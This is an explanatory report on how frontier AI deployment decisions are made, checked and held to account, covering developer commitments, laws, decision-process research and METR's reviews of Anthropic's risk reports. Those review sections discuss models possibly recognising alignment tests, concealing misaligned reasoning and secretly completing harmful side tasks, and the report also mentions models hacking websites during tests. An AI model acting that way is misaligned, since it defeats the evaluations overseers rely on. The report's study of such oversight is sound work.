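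A limit based on a single number would help with the problem Anthropic described, because companies would have less room to argue about whether a model had passed it. It would also cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go far beyond GPT-4's score, they could have built everything up to GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. OpenAI does propose using other evaluations alongside perplexity, but those would bring back some of the ambiguity.

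Each company also splits text into units in its own way, so a developer trying to stay under a limit might be able to choose a method or test texts that make its model look weaker. An agreement would therefore need a common test run by someone other than the developers.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. Three and a half years later, a shared limit was still a proposal. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the latest version "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. In September he had said that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. That is true of publishing perplexity scores, which OpenAI did alone, but less clearly true of an agreement between rivals to hold back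 their products, which competition authorities could treat as a cartel.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer can also make its promise depend on what others do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival does, and Anthropic now promises to try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Such promises are more believable than an unconditional promise to wait, because a company can keep them without falling far behind.

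The outcome depends heavily on where each company starts. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and allow itself to lower them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts with less demanding safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. These policies can produce opposite results, even though their conditions sound alike. If A and B each promise to wait until the other releases, neither has a reason to go first, and they get 10 each. If each promises to start waiting once the other does, both keep releasing and get 2 each.

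Even promises that start from the demanding standard work only if each developer can see what the other is doing. If developer A wrongly believes that developer B has released early, A will release early too, and B then has a real reason to follow. OpenAI's rule that it must first confirm a rival's release guards against acting on rumours. But a rival may gain a large lead by using a model internally, where outsiders can't see it. The clauses also do little to discourage a developer that expects to win the whole market by going first, because no later response could undo that gain.

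### Legal duties

A government can change the payoffs directly. In the example, a fine of more than 1 for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did. Neither would have to trust the other, provided the fine was certain and applied to both.

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Knowing when and why a framework changed helps the public judge whether the developer learned something or was evading a commitment. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of what investors think Anthropic is worth, so publicity will probably deter a developer of that size more than the fine will.

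A law that enforces companies' own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. This was legally prudent, since a company that can be punished for missing an ambitious goal will prefer to keep that goal out of the binding text. To avoid this, legislators would have to set minimum safeguards themselves and decide when a developer must stop.

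Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic really believed the problem was collective, it should have been pushing harder for such rules. In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its own promise to hold models back, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

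## Does a structured process lead to better decisions?

A law can require a developer to hold back a dangerous model, but someone still has to judge whether the model is dangerous. Supporters of structured decision processes believe that people make predictable errors in these judgements and that a procedure can correct many of them. Sceptics believe that procedures mostly add paperwork and false comfort. Psychologists have tested several procedures in experiments, and some worked much better than others.

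### Good decisions with bad results

The outcome of a single decision is a poor test of how good the decision was. With a 15% chance of a hidden fault, fully deploying the untested claims agent is a bad bet for the insurer. But there is an 85% chance that the agent is sound and the manager's decision looks like a good one.

People mistakenly judge a decision by its outcome even when they have all the relevant facts. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had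 the same information in both versions.

In a later experiment, 40 people rated decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. People rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A company that withholds an AI system usually escapes blame for missing a good outcome, since wrongly rejecting a system leaves little evidence.

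Most people accept in principle that the result shouldn't count when they rate a decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students about this, and the seven who agreed had still rated successes higher. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said that results shouldn't count. The bias may not affect every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance results change how ethical a decision seems.

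Learning the result also changes how likely people think it was. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 people, in which those who learned of a harmful outcome judged harm to have been more probable. To review a decision fairly, a firm therefore needs a record of the probabilities people gave beforehand.

Outsiders who don't know what the decider knew can still learn something from results. Suppose 1,000 careless insurers deploy an agent without testing it, and 1,000 careful ones test the agent and deploy it only if it passes. With the same error rates as before, 150 careless insurers and 30 careful ones end up using a faulty agent. If an insurer's agent is faulty, the chance that the insurer was careless is 83%. If the agent is sound, the chance is still 53%. A bad result is therefore a good reason to examine how a company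 made its decision, but there is little reason to skip that examination when the result is good. Yet people don't usually investigate decisions that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey point out.

### Judging a decision before the result is known

Decision analysts judge a decision by what people knew and could have done at the time. Carl Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer set out a standard list of criteria in their 2016 book *Decision Quality*. The examples here apply that list to the insurer.

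| Element | What a good decision needs | How the insurer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The right question | It asks which agent to buy, when a simpler claims form would save more |
| Options | Real alternatives | It compares full deployment only with doing nothing |
| Information | Relevant, reliable facts and honest uncertainty | It uses the vendor's results on motor claims to judge water-damage claims |
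| Values | Clear priorities and tradeoffs | It never decides whether customers' losses count |
| Reasoning | A choice that follows from the rest | It deploys the agent because it is probably sound, ignoring the size of the possible loss |
| Commitment to act | People and money to carry out the choice | It agrees to a trial but gives nobody time to check the results |

Doing very well on one element can't make up for failing on another. An exact estimate of the chance of a fault is little use to an insurer that never considered a trial. The list helps a reviewer find such gaps, but it only defines a good decision, so it can't show that any technique produces one.

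### Rules and overall impressions

People can combine evidence in their heads or with a rule. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls the first method clinical and the second mechanical. Panel members who discuss a patient and then form an opinion are using the clinical method, and people who add up test scores with an equation are using the mechanical one. The psychologist Paul Meehl had argued in a 1954 book that simple statistical rules usually predict people's behaviour at least as well as experts do.

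The evidence since then has mostly supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in only a few. In many studies the two methods did about equally well, which still favours the mechanical method if it costs less.

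A rule gives the same answer each time it gets the same facts, while an expert's answer may depend on mood or on the previous case. People are good at gathering evidence but less good at weighing it. A company can therefore have experts judge each part of the evidence, then combine their judgements with a rule. It doesn't need years of data to set the weights, because rules with equal weights often predict nearly as well as rules with carefully fitted ones, as Robyn Dawes showed in 1979.

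Rules do worst in situations their writers didn't foresee. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A rule that used only OpenAI's test scores would have approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update, regardless of how the company's expert testers felt about it.

Few people who make such decisions for a living use rules. *Holistic and mechanical combination in psychological assessment* surveyed 323 people in psychological assessment and personnel work in several Western countries. Many said they mostly combined information by overall judgement, usually in teams.

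### Rating the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a compromise that leaves the final judgement to people but delays it. The decision-makers first list a few qualities that matter. Different people then rate each quality from the evidence, without hearing one another's views. Nobody discusses the overall choice until all the ratings are complete, unless someone finds a fact that rules an option out.

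The insurer might rate its claims agent's accuracy on old claims, the harm from its worst likely mistake, how quickly staff would notice a fault, and how easily they could take the work back. The person who rates accuracy shouldn't know that the vendor gave an impressive demonstration. The directors would see all four ratings before anyone argued for a roll-out.

Independence matters because it lets errors cancel out. If four people each make an estimate with a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of 5 points. If they talk first and their errors become correlated at 0.6, the average has a typical error of 8.4 points, so most of the benefit of asking four people is lost.

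The best evidence for a structured process comes from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's general interview with separate ratings of six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six predicted recruits' performance better than the interviewers' overall impressions had. An intuitive judgement made after the ratings was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction. Dozens of later studies found that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions than unstructured ones.

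Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony offer much less evidence for business strategy. They describe a venture capital firm whose members said the method saved time and improved several investments, but they acknowledge that measuring its effects will take years. They report no controlled test of the full method.

They also advise against fixed weights for the ratings, partly because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition. That advice may help get a board to use the method, but it gives up some of the advantage that Grove and colleagues found. A firm could also calculate a simple average and ask any director who disagrees with it to explain why in writing.

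### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, team members imagine that their plan has already failed badly and write down the reasons. The exercise makes it easier to raise doubts, because everyone has been asked for them.

In *The premortem*, Collins quotes a popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The claim comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The experiment looked at how many reasons people gave and what kind, so it is weak evidence that the reasons were correct.

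Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In one that Collins describes, by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students evaluated a university's plan for responding to a security breach, and the premortem again lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did.

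Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were too confident. If the insurer's 15% is right but a vivid premortem raises the directors' estimate to 30%, too high for a trial to be worthwhile, they will reject an agent they should have tried.

Some studies have looked at what people do after a premortem. In a field experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military review. They committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer. But *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found no such practical benefit in four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made people less confident but no more likely to act to improve their results. It also led them to blame imagined failures on causes outside their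 control, such as luck.

The finding may not apply fully to AI developers, because a company has more control over its own product than people who bet on basketball have over the result. It still suggests a change to the pre-mortem dissents in OpenAI's training guidelines. OpenAI could ask each writer to name at least one cause of failure that the company controls, such as leaving a model unmonitored, and the change that would remove it. Staff can do little about a cause such as unusually clever attackers.

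### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop intelligence analysts from settling on their first explanation. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and rejects the explanations with the most evidence against them.

Suppose customers start appealing more of the claims agent's refusals. The agent may be misreading a clause, a storm may have produced unusually contentious claims, or a consumer group may be encouraging appeals. Longer phone queues at the insurer would fit all three explanations, so they don't help to tell them apart. If appeals against refusals by human staff have risen just as much, that is evidence against the first explanation.

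The method has a strong reputation among intelligence agencies, but controlled trials have been less favourable. In a small 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and co-authors, it reduced confirmation bias only among people without experience of intelligence analysis. A more direct 2018 test by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami involved 50 intelligence analysts, about half of whom had just learned the method. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of several groups, using information from which the researchers could calculate the correct answers. Those who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate than the other analysts'.

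One possible reason is that the method encourages people to count the evidence against an explanation without weighing how strong it is. Simple arithmetic helped much more. The average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly and then averaged them across analysts. This fits the finding that people gather evidence well but combine it badly. A developer investigating a strange test result can still use Heuer's table to check that it has considered several explanations, but it shouldn't treat the table's result as a probability.

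### Answering for the process or the result

A 1999 research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that expecting to justify a decision to others doesn't reliably improve people's judgement. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that a well-informed audience whose views they don't know will ask them to explain how they decided. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend their choice.

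Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that people usually think better when they expect to be judged on how they decide than when they expect to be judged on the result. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, for example, people who expected to be judged on their decision process put less extra money into a failing product than those who expected to be judged on the outcome.

A later and much larger experiment complicated this advice. Welton Chang and co-authors, including Tetlock, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. People accountable only for accuracy forecast better than those accountable only for process, and the gap grew over time, but the process group was better at sharing useful knowledge with others. People accountable for both also forecast better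 than those accountable only for process.

The forecasters answered many questions and regularly found out whether they were right, so luck mattered less and they could learn. If staff check a sample of claims every month, the manager of the claims agent is in a similar position, and the insurer can reasonably hold her to both standards. An executive who approves three frontier models a year gets far less feedback, so a company that rewards the executive only for launches without a disaster will mostly reward luck.

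### The case against procedures

Sceptics say that people who have to follow a checklist just learn to tick the boxes. Some of the best evidence on checklists comes from surgery. In 2009 a study of eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when surgical teams adopted a safety checklist from the World Health Organization. When 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists, partly because the province required them to report their use, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Supporters reply that the eight hospitals had trained and supported their staff. If they're right, a company can't expect much from simply ordering its employees to fill in a checklist.

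Another complaint is that people give more weight to what they can measure than to what matters more. Suppose the insurer scores its agent 9 out of 10 on speed, cost per claim, uptime and customer satisfaction, but 2 on how well staff could detect a fault. The average is 7.6, which looks good, but the agent could lose millions before anyone noticed a problem. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend identifying make-or-break qualities and assessing them first. This works if people recognise the vital quality in advance, but a team that lists only what its software already reports will leave it out.

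The most serious objection is that a procedure can make a choice look legitimate after someone has made it. In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March argued that organisations collect more information than they use, partly because collecting it makes them look rational. A structured process used this way may be worse than none, because outsiders who see a thick file will ask fewer questions.

A company can partly test whether its review process improves decisions by counting how often reviews change a proposal. If 50 proposals in a row pass without a change, the share that reviews change is probably below 6%. If each review costs 20,000 euros, the average change would have to save at least about 330,000 euros to justify the cost. The count isn't conclusive, since managers may prepare better proposals when they expect a review. But a company that can't name one deployment it delayed, narrowed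 or dropped because of its process has little evidence that the process works.

### How far the evidence applies to AI deployment

None of these experiments involved a decision to deploy an AI system. The evidence is most relevant to organisations that make many similar choices and soon see the results, such as a hospital group that evaluates dozens of diagnostic tools. Such a group can rate each tool the same way, combine the ratings with a rule, and check after a year whether the rule led to the right choices.

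A frontier developer makes too few major releases to learn whether a structured process works by comparing outcomes. If the process cut the share of bad deployments from 15% to 10%, researchers would need nearly 700 decisions with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A developer with ten major releases a year would take about 70 years to supply one of the two groups. Some of the harm might also appear only long after release, or never come to light.

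A simple count of bad deployments would also treat all errors alike, so a process that prevented nine minor failures and let through one catastrophe would score well. Most of the experiments have the same limitation, because they measured average accuracy, confidence or the number of reasons people gave. Grove and colleagues' 10% advantage for rules is weak evidence of how rules perform in the rare cases that matter most.

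The case for a structured process in frontier releases depends more on how little effort it takes than on proof that it works. Independent ratings and written probabilities take little time compared with training a model, and they address errors that psychologists have found in many other settings. There is less reason to rely on a premortem or a table of competing hypotheses to show that a release is safe.

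A developer can also test whether its process gives consistent decisions before seeing how those decisions turn out. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe "noise audits", in which professionals who are supposed to be interchangeable assess the same case separately. They report that these assessments often differ by 50% or more. A developer could give the same test results and description of safeguards to two panels that don't talk to each other. If one panel would release the model and the other would hold it back, the developer learns before launch that the decision depends on who makes it. If the panels agree, they may still share a mistake.

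## How decision processes are checked and who answers for them

Two panels inside one company can make the same mistake, and both work for the same chief executive, so someone else has to be able to examine how the company decided. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which a decider has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decider may face consequences.

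Accountability for a deployment decision requires a named decider, a record of the reasons, someone entitled to ask about them, and a consequence if the answers are bad. An insurer that publishes a long account of its AI claims agent is being transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody can demand the figures it left out. Without a record of reasons, fines can be based only on bad results, which are weak evidence of a bad decision.

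### Inside the organisation

Large companies in many industries have an internal audit department that checks whether other departments manage risk as they claim to. Under the usual "three lines" model, the teams that build and run a product manage its risks, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board instead of the chief executive. Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers need internal auditors, who could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

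An internal auditor at the insurer would examine ten past deployments rather than retest the claims agent. She would find out whether the tests came before the decision, whether the directors saw the bad results, and whether anyone was really checking the monthly sample of claims.

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In 2026 it discovered that they had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 contractors had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there were no logs for the usual reviews. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It had rated the risk very low in a report published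 in February, during this gap. In August it revised that rating to low.

An auditor could have found the gap by tracing a few real requests through the system, but probably not by reading the policy and interviewing the people who wrote it. Schuett acknowledges that the benefits of internal audit depend on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. He also warns that it slows work down and that senior managers can capture it.

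Boards have more power than auditors but usually know less, because they depend on managers for information. Anthropic has tried to correct this for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission. According to Anthropic's policy log, the trust has had the right since April 2026 to receive regular briefings and to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz counts the trust, the board and the chief executive among those who can veto big advances in capability.

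A board also needs to hear from people who disagree. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that senior staff had argued on both sides about whether to raise its rating for misalignment. The disclosure came from a review of the draft by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the company had given access to internal messages, documents and code. The review also criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. An AI reviewer can read far more internal messages than a director can, but a model assessing its own maker's models has a conflict of interest, which the review acknowledged.

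Employees who see a rule being broken need a way to report it without losing their jobs. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could have lost their vested shares for criticising the company. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation, and in March 2026 it published a version that lets employees ask informally whether something breaks its scaling policy. This matters because employees often have only a suspicion, and it is frightening to make a formal accusation just to check it.

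### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times between October 2025 and May 2026. It had access to confidential material and could question the company's staff.

| Review | Claim under review | Confidential access | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, staff interviews | Agreed; some reasoning overconfident |
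| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 poses a very low but not negligible risk of the same kind | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed; several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Agreed; the report's evidence inadequate |

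Anthropic (2025) asked METR and an internal stress-testing team to comment on its redactions as well as its argument. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers judged the redactions justified. This check is useful because the public can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing to the company. The reviewers also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, but they had to take many of its answers on trust.

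Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2025) replied that simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in the model's written text. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR's significant objections fell from 6 to 3 and its minor ones from 17 to 9.

By early 2026 the disagreement was more serious. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised two main objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

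Five of the 16 had at first answered differently, with three saying this was likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no evidence of heavy pressure, but noted that Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. To make the check fair, Anthropic would also have had to question some of the other 11.

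Anthropic privately told METR's reviewers that its test of whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

### The employee survey

METR examined the survey more closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this time with access to the questions. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who put it at one in a thousand, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. The survey's wording also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could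 have nudged people towards that box.

A trial METR published in 2025 gave it another reason for doubt. Experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Employees who misjudge how much a model helps them today may also misjudge what it could do after three months of improvements.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic asked whether AI could fully replace researchers, but a model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction might still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

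METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and nobody had credibly reported otherwise after months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Anthropic didn't have those months of use when it released the model. Its conclusion therefore looks correct, but the case it published was too weak.

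### Why METR published two versions

For both 2026 reviews, METR published one version about the report it had received and another about a revised report. It recommends that readers start with the original version, both for the sabotage report (METR, 2026) and for automated research (METR, 2026). The original version shows how well the developer reasoned before a critic helped. The updated version shows which objections still apply to the text Anthropic was expected to publish. If METR published only the updated version, a developer could submit a weak argument, let the reviewer repair it, and appear to have been careful from the start.

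The two versions also show what kind of criticism Anthropic acted on. After the March review, METR withdrew 2 significant and 6 minor objections, including one that Anthropic had not stated in clear, testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objection about models recognising tests.

The changes expected in May were smaller. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the follow-up question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked about. METR still had all four of its significant objections to the reasoning. Counting withdrawn objections can therefore make a revision look more substantial than it is.

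METR's independence also had limits. Both 2026 reviews went to Anthropic for approval, and the company could have vetoed their publication. It didn't, and the only redaction was one minor point that METR reworded. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

The reviews came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic launched the model in early February, and METR sent the company its final drafts on automated research on 27 April. By then Anthropic had given its partners the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. A review finished after launch can still improve the next decision or support withdrawing the model.

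METR also hadn't reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later had to correct its rating. An outside review of one part of a risk report is no evidence that the other parts are accurate.

The trust had the power to request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not used it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trust should at least request one next time, although he was impressed by how much bad news Anthropic had volunteered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets review of its risk reports by credible outsiders as an aim, so the company can still publish a report without it.

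METR has also piloted a review of several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. None had the right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently. METR says the pilot was not designed for robust accountability, and admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced which redactions it challenged.

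### Scores from outside

Outsiders without special access can still compare what companies publish. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and co-authors graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. One criterion is having a go/no-go protocol, a written procedure for deciding whether a model may proceed.

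The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would have reached 52%, which means companies could have made much of the improvement the researchers wanted by copying each other. The most common gaps included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear threshold for pausing development.

These scores measure companies' documents, so a company with a precise go/no-go protocol that it ignores can outscore a careful company that writes vaguely. Documents can also change quickly. Anthropic replaced its framework, including its promise to pause, less than three months after the study appeared. A low score is more informative than a high one, because if a company hasn't written down who decides, outsiders can't hold it to anything, however well its staff behave.

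The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a safety index that tries to cover conduct as well. A panel of experts grades each company on its risk assessments, current harms, safety framework, plans for controlling very advanced AI, governance, and willingness to share information. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba Cloud came last with a D−. No company scored above a D on plans for controlling very advanced AI.

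Some of the index's evidence is about behaviour, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks. Much of the rest depends on what companies disclose, so a good grade partly rewards openness. This encourages companies to publish more, but a safeguard that is off without anyone knowing wouldn't show up in a grade. For example, Anthropic got the joint highest grade when its classifiers had already been off for contractors' chats for seven months.

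### Laws, letters and agreements

A law can give someone outside the company a right to ask. Williams and Freund note that companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The details differ considerably:

- **California.** SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Besides publishing a framework, large developers must report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require an outside audit.
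- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 nobody has yet had to comply with its main duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.
- **Illinois.** Audits are due to begin in 2028. Until then, the state's approach can't tell anyone how well compulsory audits work.
- **European Union.** Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

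A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros would face a maximum European fine of 600 million euros, several hundred times California's maximum of 1 million dollars per violation. The power to examine the model may matter more than the fine, because it lets officials test a company's claims for themselves.

Asking for information without the power to compel an answer often produces little. After Anthropic's models hacked real websites during tests, members of Congress asked the company for information about it. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they called its unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning" and asked whether and when it would publish METR's findings on the incidents in full. Individual members can embarrass a company with a letter, but compelling an answer takes a subpoena, which a congressional committee can issue.

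The main federal arrangement is a voluntary White House accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Under it, the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures are sensible, but the accord isn't legally enforceable. A company could choose a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor may see, or withdraw when the findings become inconvenient.

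Outside evaluators who arrive late and see only what a company sends them are a problem that embedded evaluators could solve. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for a long period, with access closer to an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors are a step towards that. METR had already tried a narrower version at Anthropic, where an embedded team tested internal defences by attacking them.

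American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and they rotate the examiners to keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they supervise. Evaluators of AI developers face the same danger with less protection than bank examiners, whom a bank can't remove. An evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to save its objections for the worst problems, as METR did in its multi-company pilot.

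| Arrangement | Named decider | Record of reasons | Who can ask | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Checks whether there is one | Checks it against practice | Auditors, for the board | Whatever the board decides |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | No | Yes, with objections | METR, within agreed limits | Bad publicity |
| Framework scores | Only on paper | Public documents only | Nobody | Bad publicity |
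| California's SB 53 | Company describes its governance | Framework and model reports | State officials | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | No | Technical documents | European Commission | Large fine, restriction or withdrawal |
| White House accord | Board committee | Depends on the company | Outside auditor | None in law |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Yes, if they can publish | Evaluators, while they have access | Bad publicity |

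Few of these arrangements identify the person who approved a release. The company pays any fine, and that person may have left by then. The US rule does identify someone, because it requires a federal official to sign for the remaining risk of a high-impact system. A company could adopt the same rule now.

### Questions for any deployment decision

Suppose the insurer fully deployed its claims agent after the agent passed the test, and a consumer group wants to know whether the insurer decided well. The group can't repeat the tests, but it can ask questions whose answers someone could check later.

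| Question | An answer someone can check | An answer nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did you approve? | This version, for small claims in German, for 12 months, excluding water damage | AI-assisted claims handling |
| Who could have stopped it? | The head of risk, whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings | The leadership team was aligned |
| What else did you consider? | A limited trial and no deployment | Several leading vendors |
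| How likely did you think a serious fault was, and what figure would have changed your choice? | 3.8% after the test; above 8.3% we would have run a trial | The risk was very low |
| What could your test have missed? | The clause we rewrote in January, so staff handle those claims | The agent passed every test |
| Whose losses did you count? | Only our own; customers can appeal to a person | We put customers first |
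| Who disagreed? | One director wanted a trial; her note and our reply are on file | We reached a consensus |
| What will make you stop? | Appeals against more than 5% of refusals in a month | We monitor the system continuously |
| Which outsiders saw the evidence, and could you block their report? | An auditor who saw all the test results and can publish without our approval | Independent experts were consulted |
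| What happens to the decider if these answers prove false? | The board reviews her authority to approve systems | We take responsibility very seriously |

A checkable answer isn't always a good one. The insurer said clearly that it counted only its own losses. The consumer group should object, because counting customers' losses from a fault could change the decision from full deployment to a trial, but the group can object only because the insurer's answer was clear.

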